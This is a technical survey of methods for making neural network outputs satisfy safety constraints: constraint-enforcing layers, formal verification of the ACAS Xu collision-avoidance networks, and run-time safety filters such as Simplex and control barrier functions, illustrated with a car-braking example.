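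*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) calculates the true nearest point by repeated approximation for convex constraints, including curved ones. For linear limits l ≤ My ≤ u, it introduces extra variables v = My. The pairs (y, v) that satisfy this equation form a flat surface, and the pairs with v between l and u form a box. Projecting onto either shape is easy. The layer alternates between them and approaches the nearest point that lies in both, provided that some point satisfies the inequalities with room to spare. After a finite number of rounds, the output satisfies the equality constraints exactly but the inequalities only approximately.

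Constante Flores, Chen and Li (2025), in *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules*, avoid projection onto the inequalities altogether. They train a task network for accuracy and separately calculate a safe network, a simple linear function whose output satisfies the constraints for every input in a stated range. The final output is

(1 − α) × task output + α × safe output,

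with α as small as the constraints permit. Suppose the task network proposes −2 and the safe network full braking, −6. The proposal misses the limit of −4.31 by 2.31, and full braking has 1.69 to spare, so α = 2.31/(2.31 + 1.69) ≈ 0.58 and the result is −4.31. With one output this agrees with projection, but with several outputs the pull towards the safe point can increase the error. The guarantee also covers only the stated input range. Outside it, the safe network may violate a constraint too, and a calculated α above 1 is one sign of this.

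### What the approximation theorems assume

A layer could guarantee safety by always returning the same harmless output, but the network could then represent no other function. Universal approximation theorems rule out this loss of expressiveness. They state that for any target function whose values always lie in C(x), and any tolerance, some choice of weights brings the constrained network within that tolerance of the target. For nearest-point projection, this follows from non-expansion, because projecting the raw output never moves it farther from a target in C(x).

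The theorems assume that the unconstrained network can approximate the target and that C(x) is never empty. HardNet's theorem also requires the constraints to be independent, their coefficients to vary continuously with the input, and the input to come from a closed and bounded region. CAffNet's theorem drops the independence condition but requires the limits, as well as the coefficients, to vary continuously. The decision-rule theorem assumes a family of safe networks whose averages come close to every member of C(x), which linear safe networks may not satisfy. None of the theorems shows that training will find the right weights or how large the network must be.

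### Results of the experiments

Most of the tests use simulated robots or optimisation problems, where the correct answer is known and a conventional solver provides the comparison.

| Layer | Task | Violations | Quality | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardNet | Drive a simulated robot past two obstacles | None | Cost 519; penalty-trained network 480 | 2.7 ms; penalty-trained network 0.2 ms |
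| CAffNet | Solve 1,000 problems with 5 outputs each | None | Objective −0.343; solver −0.349 (lower is better) | 1.3 s; solver 25.7 s |
| Decision rules | Set the generators of a 200-node power grid | None | 0.99% above the lowest cost | 2.5 ms; solver 5.5 ms |

In the robot test, the penalty-trained network achieved its lower cost by violating the safety constraints. Min and Azizan also tested a conventional filter that corrects a hand-designed controller at each step. The filter was as safe as the network with built-in constraints, but its cost was 948 because it stays close to the original controller and cannot learn a better route.

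Zhao and colleagues tested HardNet and CAffNet on the same small problems. These problems have more constraints than outputs, so HardNet's guarantee did not apply, and it violated almost every equality constraint, though by small amounts. HardNet was several hundred times faster than CAffNet. In a robot test with three obstacles, HardNet violated 2.6% of the constraints and the robot collided, while CAffNet violated none but had almost twice the cost.

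Whether decision rules are worth using depends on the size of the problem. Constante Flores and colleagues found no constraint violations on any of their six tasks, but the commercial solver Gurobi was faster on the four smallest and gave the exact optimum. On the two largest, their network was about twice as fast as Gurobi, and its solutions were roughly 1% worse. The safe network alone was 9% to 49% worse than the optimum, so the quality of the solutions comes mostly from the task network.

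Grontas and colleagues tested problems with up to 1,000 outputs, 500 equality constraints and 500 inequality constraints. They counted a problem as solved if no constraint was violated by more than 0.001 and the objective value was within 5% of the optimum. Πnet solved the vast majority. DC3, a 2021 method that repairs outputs through a series of small corrections, left large violations on the biggest problems.

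### Training through the layer

Projection can also hinder learning. Suppose the network outputs −2 for a training image whose correct command is −5, and the layer returns −4.31. If a small change in the weights moved the raw output to −2.1, the layer would still return −4.31. The error would be the same, so this image gives the training algorithm no direction in which to adjust the weights. This may be the cause when the training error stops falling while the layer is still correcting most outputs.

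*Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (Schneider and Kuhn, 2026) replaces projection with a mapping that never sends two raw outputs to the same point. The layer starts from a fixed point inside C(x), such as −5.15 for the car, finds where the line from there to the raw output leaves C(x), and goes most of the way to that boundary. The further away the raw output is, the closer the result is to the boundary, so raw outputs of −2 and −2.1 give slightly different commands.

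In dividing money among 11 assets, with at most 25% in each, this layer achieved a Sharpe ratio (return relative to its variability) of 0.70, against 0.44 for nearest-point projection. It took 0.76 ms, against 5.81 ms for projection. In distributing taxis among 150 zones, it served 84% of demand, against 72% for projection, but HardNet and DC3 also reached 84%. The lost training signal is therefore a problem for nearest-point projection, though it does not affect every layer or task equally.

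With this layer, the car can brake at close to −6 m/s² but never at exactly that rate. The layer also changes outputs that were already allowed, so developers cannot attach it to a network that has already been trained. Its approximation theorem applies only when the constraint set does not change with the input.

Training with the layer in place still matters for the other designs. When Zhao and colleagues attached CAffNet's layer to a robot controller only after training, the robot satisfied the constraints but got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal.

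### Ordering constraints for classifiers

A classifier scores each class and chooses the one with the highest score. Constraints on classifiers therefore usually concern the order of the scores, such as "within 40 m, 'brake' scores higher than 'coast'". Projection is poorly suited to these constraints because it can produce ties. If "brake" scores 3 and "coast" scores 5, projection changes both scores to 4, so neither class scores higher.

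A layer can swap scores instead. It searches for an order of the classes that satisfies every constraint, then assigns the existing scores in that order. In the example, "brake" receives 5 and "coast" receives 3. The layer keeps the network's original top class first whenever the constraints allow it. If a third class, "steer", had the highest score, it would stay on top, and the layer would swap the other two only if necessary. Leino and colleagues (2021) call networks with such a layer self-correcting.

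The layer can also handle alternatives, such as a requirement that either "brake" or "steer" score higher than "coast", by trying each in turn. If the constraints form a cycle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, no order satisfies them and the layer has to report an error.

### Empty sets, separate regions and unfinished calculations

Some layers return an output even when C(x) is empty. At 20 m/s and 30 m from the obstacle, the braking condition requires an acceleration of −8.23 m/s² or lower, but the brakes can reach only −6 m/s². Given a raw output of −2, HardNet's formula returns −8.23, which the car cannot carry out. The conflict is easy to detect beforehand because the upper limit on the command (−8.23) is below the lower limit (−6).

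When the allowed outputs form separate regions, the set is not convex, and projection can increase the error. Suppose a car has to steer at least 5 degrees to the left or right of an obstacle, and the correct choice is 5 degrees left. If the network outputs 1 degree right, projection returns 5 degrees right, and the error grows from 6 degrees to 10. Averaging the two allowed choices would be worse, since it would steer the car straight at the obstacle. A command that flips between left and right when the camera image changes slightly is a warning sign of this problem. Engineers can restore convexity by choosing a side before the layer runs, but they lose every solution on the other side.

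For nonlinear constraints, *HardNet++* (2026) replaces each constraint with a linear approximation near the current output, makes a cautious correction, and repeats. Under certain conditions, this reduces the violations to any desired level. *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening* (Goertzen, Bae and Azizan, 2026) speeds up the method by skipping inequalities that the output satisfies comfortably. On a 118-node power grid with 835 constraints, the faster version needed 100 rounds instead of 500 and took 6.1 ms instead of 34.4 ms. A conventional solver took 11.4 seconds, but it ran on two processor cores, while the network ran on a graphics processor that handled 200 cases together. Small violations remained, and the convergence proof does not cover this problem for arbitrary raw outputs.

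In the same experiment, after 100 rounds without skipping, the network's solutions cost 2.94% less on average than the solver's and were cheaper in all 200 test cases. They were cheaper because the calculation was unfinished and they still violated the constraints, so engineers should be suspicious when a network appears to beat a reliable optimiser in every case. Another weakness of the faster version is that its output for one input can depend on which other inputs the computer processes at the same time. A test result may therefore not repeat in operation, where inputs are grouped differently.

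Engineers can allow for a known numerical error by tightening the limit, for example from −4.31 to −4.32 if the calculation may be off by 0.01. They should also check the final output by substituting it into the original inequalities. This takes a few multiplications and catches violations caused by empty sets, dependent constraints and calculations that stopped too early. If the check fails, the car uses its fallback.

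## Proving that the network obeys the constraint, and replacing it where the proof fails

An enforcement layer corrects the network's output every time the network runs. Engineers can also use offline verification, in which they leave the network unchanged and prove before deployment that its output already lies in C(x) for every input x in some region. This adds no computation at run time, and a failed attempt often produces a counterexample, a specific input at which the network violates the constraint. Where engineers have no proof, they can replace the network's output with one they trust.

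Suppose the braking network received the gap and the speed as two plain numbers. At 20 m/s, a command of −4.93 m/s² or lower meets the constraint at every gap from 35 m to 36 m. If a verifier (a program that carries out such proofs) shows that the network's command stays at or below −4.93 m/s² throughout that range, the network meets the constraint there.

### Exact solvers and interval bounds

Most verifiers were built for networks of ReLU units, which compute max(0, x). A unit is active if its input is positive, and it then passes the input on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and returns 0. For any choice of active and inactive units, the network is a linear function, and a standard algorithm can determine whether any input violates the constraint. An exact solver searches through these choices until it finds a violation or has ruled them all out. With n units there are up to 2ⁿ choices,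 and *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Interval bounds take much less computation. The verifier starts with the range of each input and calculates the lowest and highest value each unit could take, layer by layer. The calculated output range always contains the true one, but it can be far too wide.

For example, a network might have one input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden units, both equal to max(0, x). Its output y is the first unit minus the second, so y is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives each unit the range 0 to 1, then subtracts the ranges as if the units could vary independently, so y appears to lie between −1 and 1. This calculation therefore does not prove that |y| ≤ 0.5, even though the property is true.

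Splitting the input range in half solves the problem. Both units lie between 0 and 0.5 when x does, and between 0.5 and 1 when x does, so y lies between −0.5 and 0.5 in either half. Proving |y| ≤ 0.01 this way would take 100 pieces, and no finite number of pieces would prove y = 0. An exact solver needs only two cases, because y is x − x = 0 when the units are active and 0 − 0 = 0 when they are inactive.

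Splitting takes too much computation when there are many inputs, because halving each of just five input ranges gives 32 boxes. Better verifiers therefore track how each unit depends on the input. For example, if x runs from −1 to 1, max(0, x) lies between x/2 and (x + 1)/2. Subtracting these two lines shows, without splitting, that y lies between −0.5 and 0.5, whereas plain intervals again give −1 to 1.

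### A table too large for the aircraft

The standard test case for these methods is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second it issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). It chooses based on the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft (the intruder), the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

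The designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to each possible next state with a known probability. From this model they calculated a score for every advisory at every point on a grid of states. The resulting lookup table takes up more than 2 GB, while a current flight management computer cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) has 512 MB of memory.

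Kyle Julian and colleagues therefore trained 45 small networks to approximate the table, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU units. Their only purpose is to save memory, and together they need less than 3 MB. Unlike most learned components, they have a complete specification, because the table gives the correct advisory at every grid point.

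### What the Reluplex study checked

Engineers had tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulation cannot rule out errors between the tested points. Katz and colleagues built an exact solver, Reluplex, and used it to search for violations of ten properties that sensible advice should have.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold (low is good) | 45 | Proved for 41; time ran out for 4 |
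| 2. Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | 36 | Proved for 1; violated by 35 |
| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Proved for all |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in a particular region, such as "strong right" for a near intruder from the left | 1 each | Proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Time ran out |
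| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | Violated |

Reluplex extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It treats the input and output of each ReLU unit as separate variables, temporarily allows them to violate the ReLU relation, and repairs violations as it goes. It splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only after repairing that unit five times. Often, after Reluplex had split about 10% of the units, the tightened bounds determined whether each remaining unit was active or inactive, so it never came near checking 2³⁰⁰ cases. It was still slow, taking about four and a half days to complete the 41 proofs of property 1.

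The networks violated properties 2 and 8 for different reasons. They tend to repeat their previous advisory, and the researchers later accepted this as the reason for the violations of property 2, so that property was too strict. The violation of property 8 was a real error because the network's output did not match the table. The planned remedy was to retrain the network, which would also require repeating the proofs.

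### Storing the table's answer where the proof fails

Ten properties cover very little of what the table specifies. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks directly with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables on 92% to 99% of states where the correct advisory was "clear of conflict", but on only 57% to 70% of states where the aircraft had to turn. The overall accuracy looks good mainly because most states need no action.

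A safety net corrects these errors by keeping the part of the table that the network gets wrong. The method comes from Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. Christensen and colleagues describe it as follows:

1. Engineers divide the input space into boxes whose edges are the grid values of the table.
2. For each box, a verifier calculates which advisories the network can give anywhere inside it and compares them with the table. A fast method based on bounds goes first, and exact solvers handle the boxes it leaves undecided.
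3. If the verifier cannot confirm agreement, the engineers store the table's entries for that box.
4. In flight, the system first checks whether the current state lies in a stored box. If so, it uses the stored entry, and otherwise it runs the network.

The combined system agrees with the table throughout the region, however bad the network is. A poor network or a weak verifier only makes the stored part larger. Several of the same engineers later made this agreement their main argument for certification under the planned aviation standard AS6983. But the 2021 study covered only part of the problem, with both speeds fixed and no vertical separation, and that part alone had 304,000 boxes.

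The method also works without a table if engineers have a fallback. For the braking network, they could store only the list of unproved boxes and have the system brake fully in each.

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified open-source systems: HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. They checked individual grid points instead of boxes. The 40 HCAS networks were right at 99.65% of the points on average, and the nine VCAS networks at 97.77%, so the safety nets had to store about 0.35% and 2.2% of the points. The networks and safety nets together take up 4.76 MiB for HCAS and 222.83 MiB for VCAS, so either system would fit on the 512 MB computer.

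The study describes this as a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS, but it compares both with the 4 GiB needed for the much larger ACAS X. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019), which introduced the simplified systems, reported that their tables are far smaller.

| System | Grid points | Table with all scores | Safety net | Plain list, one byte per point |
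|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 2.2 million | 40.6 MB | 5.0 MB | 2.2 MB |
| VCAS | 36.5 million | 1.22 GB | 234 MB | 36.5 MB |

The safety nets are about eight and five times smaller than these tables. Much of that saving comes from dropping the scores and keeping only the best advisory. A plain list of the best advisories, whose size is calculated by simple multiplication in the last column, would be smaller than either safety net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact encoding would reduce the VCAS safety net to 20 MiB, which is smaller than the list. For HCAS, the list would still be smaller, because the networks alone take up 3.22 MiB. The study therefore shows that the method works, but not yet that it is the best way to save memory.

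Christensen and colleagues also warn against treating their sizes as estimates for a certified system. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, whereas the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots (about 1,000 feet per second). Covering the standard's full range would take about 1.2 billion states for each network instead of 53,792.

### Checking points instead of boxes

A check at grid points does not cover the inputs between them unless the system rounds every input to the grid before running the network. HCAS and VCAS do this in Christensen and colleagues' version. Jia and Rinard (2021) had proposed such rounding as a verification method in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*. Rounding left only 860,672 possible inputs to their network, and running it on all of them took under a second. The verifier ReluVal took 171 seconds to check a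 single property of the larger of their two networks.

Running the network on every possible input also avoids a problem with rounding errors, provided engineers use the same hardware and software that will fly, because they then observe the actual outputs. Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while the aircraft's computer uses floating-point arithmetic with limited precision. Reluplex itself uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues concede that its proofs are therefore not fully guaranteed.

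However, the system then responds to the nearest grid point instead of the true state. In HCAS, neighbouring directions are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift an intruder's direction by up to 4.5 degrees. The guarantee covers the table's advice for the rounded state, and engineers must show separately that this advice is also safe for the true state.

### An exact table without a network

If a complete specification exists, engineers may not need a network. Boniol and colleagues compressed the ACAS Xu tables into binary decision diagrams, which are essentially flow charts of yes-or-no questions. They numbered the grid values of each quantity and wrote each state as 30 bits. Each node tests one bit and leads to one of two other nodes, until the path ends in an answer. Where two parts of the diagram are identical, the software keeps only one copy.

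This works well for ACAS Xu because large regions of neighbouring states have the same advisory. Boniol and colleagues numbered the grid values so that neighbouring ones differ by a single bit, which makes identical parts more common. The order of the questions also affects the diagram's size. For one table, reordering them reduced the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

Each of the five tables has almost 90 million states and takes up 944 MB. The diagrams take up 1.8 to 2.8 MB each, or about 12 MB in total, and each gives the same advisory as its table at every grid point. Even a plain list of advisories would need about 90 MB per table. On a small embedded computer, a diagram took 7 microseconds on average and a network took 514.

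The diagrams also make verification simple. Engineers write a property as another diagram, and the software calculates which states violate it. If there are none, the property holds at every grid point. Boniol and colleagues found that four of the ten Reluplex properties fail on at least one of the original tables. One of these, property 5, fails on two tables, but Katz and colleagues had proved it for only one network, so the results do not conflict. Properties 1 and 2 are about scores, which the diagrams do not contain, so the new versions presumably differ from the originals. Property 8 holds on the relevant table, which confirms that its violation came from the network.

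The missing scores are the main limitation. ACAS Xu handles several nearby intruders by combining the scores for each, so diagrams without scores can handle only one intruder. Storing the scores as well would make the diagrams much larger. The networks that Katz and colleagues studied produce scores, but the HCAS and VCAS safety nets preserve only the best advisory, so they have the same limitation. For a single intruder, the diagrams are the better solution because they are exact and small, and nobody has to train or verify a network. They can't be used for camera images, because no table of correct answers exists for those.

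### When the network passes and the aircraft still collide

Property 3 requires a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. A network could satisfy it by alternating between left and right turns every second until the aircraft collide. The property constrains each output separately, but a collision depends on the sequence of outputs and on how the aircraft respond. In the braking example, a proof about the network is enough to establish safety because the engineers derived C(x) from an invariant set. The Reluplex properties came from intuitions about good advice, and nobody had shown that satisfying them all would keep the aircraft safe.

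Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, showed that the original networks can let aircraft collide even with perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight. They started from every possible collision, defined as less than 500 feet of horizontal distance with no vertical separation, and worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only the earlier states in which the networks would have given the advisory that leads to the collision. The system is unsafe if such a path reaches back to a state in which the aircraft are still out of range of each other.

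Agreement with the table would not prove that the network prevents every collision either, because the table's designers weighed the risk of a collision against unnecessary alerts and may have accepted a small risk. A safety net or decision diagram reproduces that tradeoff exactly.

Julian and Kochenderfer obtained proofs for the whole system, using their own smaller networks for HCAS and VCAS. They divided the state space into cells and used ReluVal to find every advisory the network could give in each cell. They then used the equations of motion to calculate which cells the aircraft could reach a second later, and repeated this until no new cells appeared. If no reachable cell contains a collision, the system is safe as long as the assumptions hold. HCAS needed 14.8 billion ReluVal queries and 227 hours of processor time.

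The proofs depended heavily on the assumptions about the aircraft:

- The climbing system remained provably safe when the pilot's vertical acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but not by 6.
- The turning system kept the aircraft at least 1,046 feet apart if they turned at exactly the expected rates, but a slight deviation broke the proof. Networks retrained to alert more often tolerated 0.2 degrees per second.
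- If the pilot of the climbing system could take three seconds to respond, the network could keep reversing its advice until the aircraft collided. Forbidding a second reversal restored the proof.
- With position errors of up to 5%, the proof for the turning system failed.

A proof of this kind can fail even if the aircraft would never collide, because the calculation includes some states they could never reach. A successful proof gives engineers assumptions to monitor in flight. If the aircraft turns more slowly than the proof assumes, its own instruments can detect this before the intruder is close.

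A partial proof can be useful too. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) analysed the ACAS Xu networks for an intruder first detected at 8,000 feet, with fixed speeds. In 12 days of computing, they proved safety for 90.3% of the starting states. Most of the difficult cases involved intruders from the left or right, for which they proved safety in about 75% of states. They suggest switching to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in an unproved state, which applies the safety net idea to whole encounters.

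### How far current verifiers reach

Verifiers have become much faster since 2017. Jia and Rinard mention one that settles each case of properties 1 to 4 within ten minutes, and settles property 7, which Reluplex had failed to settle, in 1.7 hours. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks that still include the ACAS Xu networks, but also large image classifiers. The winner among thirteen tools, α,β-CROWN, uses graphics processors to calculate linear bounds like those in the small example, and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. It can also handle transformers, the type of network behind chatbots.

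Proofs about these larger networks usually cover much smaller input regions. For an image classifier, the proof typically concerns whether changing each pixel of a single test image by at most a tiny amount can change the answer. A hundred such proofs cover only the immediate surroundings of a hundred images. Dividing the whole input space into boxes, as the safety net does, is infeasible because halving the range of each of 1,000 pixels would give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ boxes.

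Rounding errors also remain a problem. In earlier competitions, the organisers allowed counterexamples to miss the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could report a counterexample to it, and the rules would accept both results. Since 2026, a counterexample must meet the specification exactly to count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

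For perception, the lack of a specification is still the bigger problem. A verifier can check a network's output for every image within a certain distance of a given photograph. But formal verification often cannot handle properties about meaning, such as whether an image shows an obstacle, according to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a research workshop at the University of Pennsylvania.

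## Correcting actions at run time with safety filters

Offline proofs rarely cover every input to a network that works from camera images. A run-time check avoids this problem because it uses only the current state of the system and the action the network proposes. If that action would take the system out of its invariant set, another mechanism corrects or replaces the action. Engineers can therefore retrain the network without repeating the safety proof. The check still depends on the equations of motion and an accurate measurement of the state.

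### The Simplex architecture

A classic design called Simplex pairs an untrusted controller that performs well with a simple fallback that engineers trust, and a decision module switches between them. The untrusted controller can even be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system then levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

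The decision module has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common rule for this. Engineers take the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe and shrink it by the furthest the state can move in one time step. The module switches as soon as the state is outside the smaller set.

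In the braking example, the fallback is full braking and the original set is S, in which the margin d − v²/12 is never negative. At 20 m/s, the network could use up 13.7 m of this margin in half a second by accelerating at 2 m/s², so the module switches to full braking at any gap below 47 m. At 40 m, the network might already be braking at 3 m/s², which the constraint allows, but the module would override it. A module that also examines the proposed action can avoid such switches.

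The module also needs a rule for returning control. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), it returns control once the system is safe and stable. Returning control too early makes the two controllers alternate, which engineers call chattering. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 46.9 m. Half a second of full braking slows it to 17 m/s. At that speed a margin of 11.7 m is enough, so the network regains control. If the network coasts, the margin shrinks by 8.5 m in the next half second, and the module brakes fully again.

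Hobbs and colleagues call a system latched if the fallback stays in control until a stated release condition holds, for example until the car has stopped. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) recommends Simplex for computers with little processing power, partly because other safety filters chatter. The braking example shows that Simplex can also chatter without a suitable release condition.

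Simplex protects the system only if the fallback and the decision module run correctly in every control cycle, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out. If the operating system crashes and stops either of them, the proof no longer applies. Large systems also need many switching rules. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) derives these rules from each component's contract, so engineers don't have to analyse every combination of component states.

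### Barrier functions

A barrier-function filter corrects the proposed action only as much as necessary. Engineers start with a function h of the state that is non-negative on the invariant set and negative outside it. For the car, h = d − v²/12, which is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop.

The gap shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate a, so

dh/dt = −v − (v/6)a = −v(1 + a/6).

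At the edge of the set, where h = 0, the filter must ensure that dh/dt is not negative, which requires full braking. Nagumo's theorem states that, under some smoothness conditions, this requirement at the edge is necessary and sufficient for the system to stay in the set. But a filter that acted only at the edge would do nothing until the last moment and then brake fully. The barrier condition starts earlier:

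dh/dt ≥ −γh, with γ > 0.

The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink. This keeps the car safe because the product e^(γt)h never decreases. Its derivative is e^(γt)(dh/dt + γh), which is non-negative under the condition. Therefore h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), and h stays non-negative if it starts that way.

For the moving car, the condition becomes

a ≤ −6 + 6γh/v.

At a speed of 20 m/s and a distance of 36 m, h is 2.67 m. The acceleration limit is −4.4 m/s² with γ = 2 per second and −5.2 m/s² with γ = 1 per second. If the network proposes −2 m/s², the filter returns the limit because it is the nearest allowed command.

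The same method works for any system whose state x changes at the rate A(x) + B(x)u, where u is a list of commands. At each moment the filter solves

minimise |u − u_network|² subject to ∇h·(A(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −γh(x),

where ∇h is the gradient of h, and u must be a command that the motors and brakes can deliver. The condition is linear in u. Without limits on the commands, the solution is the projection onto a single inequality that enforcement layers use. With such limits, the filter solves a small optimisation problem instead.

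The proof assumes that the condition holds continuously, but a computer keeps each command constant until its next update. With γ = 4, the filter would allow an acceleration of −2.8 m/s² at 36 m. If the car held that command for half a second, it would be doing 18.6 m/s with 26.35 m left and would need 28.8 m to stop. Engineers therefore have to match γ to the update rate or directly calculate the state at the next decision.

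Finding h is usually the hardest part. The gap d alone would not work, because its rate of change is −v, which does not contain the command, so the filter could not use it to choose a command. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) notes more generally that a system can be within a geometric limit and still have no available action that prevents a later violation.

### Predictive filters and stored plans

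Engineers rarely find a formula for h for a complicated vehicle. A predictive filter needs only a fallback manoeuvre and a small set of states in which the system can remain safe indefinitely. For a car that set can be standing still, for an aeroplane circling, and for a spacecraft a safe orbit. At every decision the filter does the following:

1. It simulates the network's action for one step, followed by the fallback until the system reaches the small set.
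2. If the whole path is safe, the filter applies the network's action and stores the rest of the path as its new plan.
3. If the path is unsafe, the filter applies the next action of the plan it stored earlier.

*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) proves by induction that such a filter keeps the system safe at all times if it finds a safe plan at the start. After each step, the filter has either a new safe plan or the remainder of an old one. Every plan ends in the small set, so the filter can always extend it by another step. A finite simulation can therefore guarantee safety indefinitely, but only if it is exact and long enough for the car to stop. Stopping from 20 m/s takes 3.3 seconds, so the simulation needs at least seven half-second steps.

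Because the filter checks each plan separately, engineers don't have to prove in advance that the fallback always works. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) uses this to allow a neural network as the fallback. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

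Kim and colleagues compare three filters based on fallback manoeuvres. The first, model predictive shielding, is the procedure described above. The second, gatekeeper, also tries plans that follow the network for longer before switching to the fallback, and chooses the latest safe switching time. The third, backup barrier functions, calculates h by simulating the fallback, then uses the nearest-action optimisation.

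These filters can intervene unnecessarily because they allow an action only if the fallback would work afterwards. Suppose the network is steering a car around an obstacle and would clear it in two seconds, but braking after half a second would cause a collision. Model predictive shielding would override the network. With a long enough horizon, gatekeeper would find that switching to the brakes after two seconds is safe and leave the network in control. Kim and colleagues prove that, if both methods use the same fallback, gatekeeper intervenes only in states where model predictive shielding would too.

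### When the brakes are weaker than the model assumes

In the braking example, a car doing 20 m/s needs 33.3 m to stop if its brakes deliver 6 m/s², but 36.4 m if they deliver only 5.5 m/s². With 36 m left, a filter that assumes 6 m/s² still allows some commands, although a car with the weaker brakes can no longer stop in time.

Engineers can allow for this if they know a bound on the error. Suppose the car's true acceleration is a + w, where a is the command and w is between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s². Keeping h and assuming the worst w in the barrier condition gives a ≤ −6.5 + 6γh/v. This is not enough, because the filter can still let the car get so close that no available command satisfies the condition. At 36 m and γ = 2, the condition allows −4.9 m/s², which is within the car's range. As h approaches zero, however, the limit approaches −6.5 m/s², and the car cannot brake harder than 6 m/s².

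The engineers must therefore also shrink the set. With guaranteed braking of 5.5 m/s², the new function is h′ = d − v²/11, and the worst case is

dh′/dt ≥ −v − (2v/11)(a + 0.5).

Requiring the right-hand side to be at least −γh′ gives

a ≤ −6 + 5.5γh′/v.

Full braking now satisfies the condition at every state in the new set. At 20 m/s and 40 m, with γ = 2, the filter requires −4 m/s² instead of the original −2. At 36 m, h′ is negative, so the filter would have made the car slow down earlier.

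For a general system with an unknown disturbance of length at most W in its rate of change, the tightened condition is

∇h·(A(x) + B(x)u) − |∇h|W ≥ −γh(x).

The extra term accounts for such a disturbance reducing dh/dt by at most |∇h|W. The guarantee holds indefinitely, provided that the disturbance never exceeds W and that, at every state in the set, some available command satisfies the condition. The car can partly check the bound by comparing commanded and measured acceleration, and a difference above 0.5 m/s² means the assumption has failed. But this check may miss an icy road during gentle braking, because the tyres may slip only when the car brakes hard.

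### Random disturbances without a bound

Some disturbances, such as gusts or wheel slip, have no useful upper limit. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, note that if a system receives a new random disturbance from an unbounded distribution at every step, it will eventually leave the safe set with probability 1. A guarantee can then cover only a limited number of steps. Their condition on each command is

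P(h(next state) ≥ αh(current state)) ≥ 1 − δ, with α between 0 and 1.

If the system is safe now, it is therefore still safe after one step with probability at least 1 − δ. Multiplying these conditional probabilities over H steps gives

P(safe for H steps) ≥ (1 − δ)^H.

The bound weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. With δ = 0.1, it guarantees only a 12% probability of staying safe over 20 steps. Raising that probability to 99% requires a δ of about 0.0005, and guaranteeing 99.9% over an hour of half-second steps requires a δ of about one in seven million.

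The exact distribution of the disturbances is seldom known. If only the mean and variance of h(next state) − αh(current state) are known, Cantelli's inequality shows that the condition holds when the mean is at least √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations above zero. That is 3 standard deviations for δ = 0.1 but about 45 for δ = 0.0005, so with this little information, the system must act very cautiously to get a strong guarantee. Other versions use recorded disturbances, and their guarantees hold only with a stated confidence because the recordings may be unrepresentative by chance. All versions assume that the disturbances come from one unchanging distribution and that a suitable command exists in every safe state.

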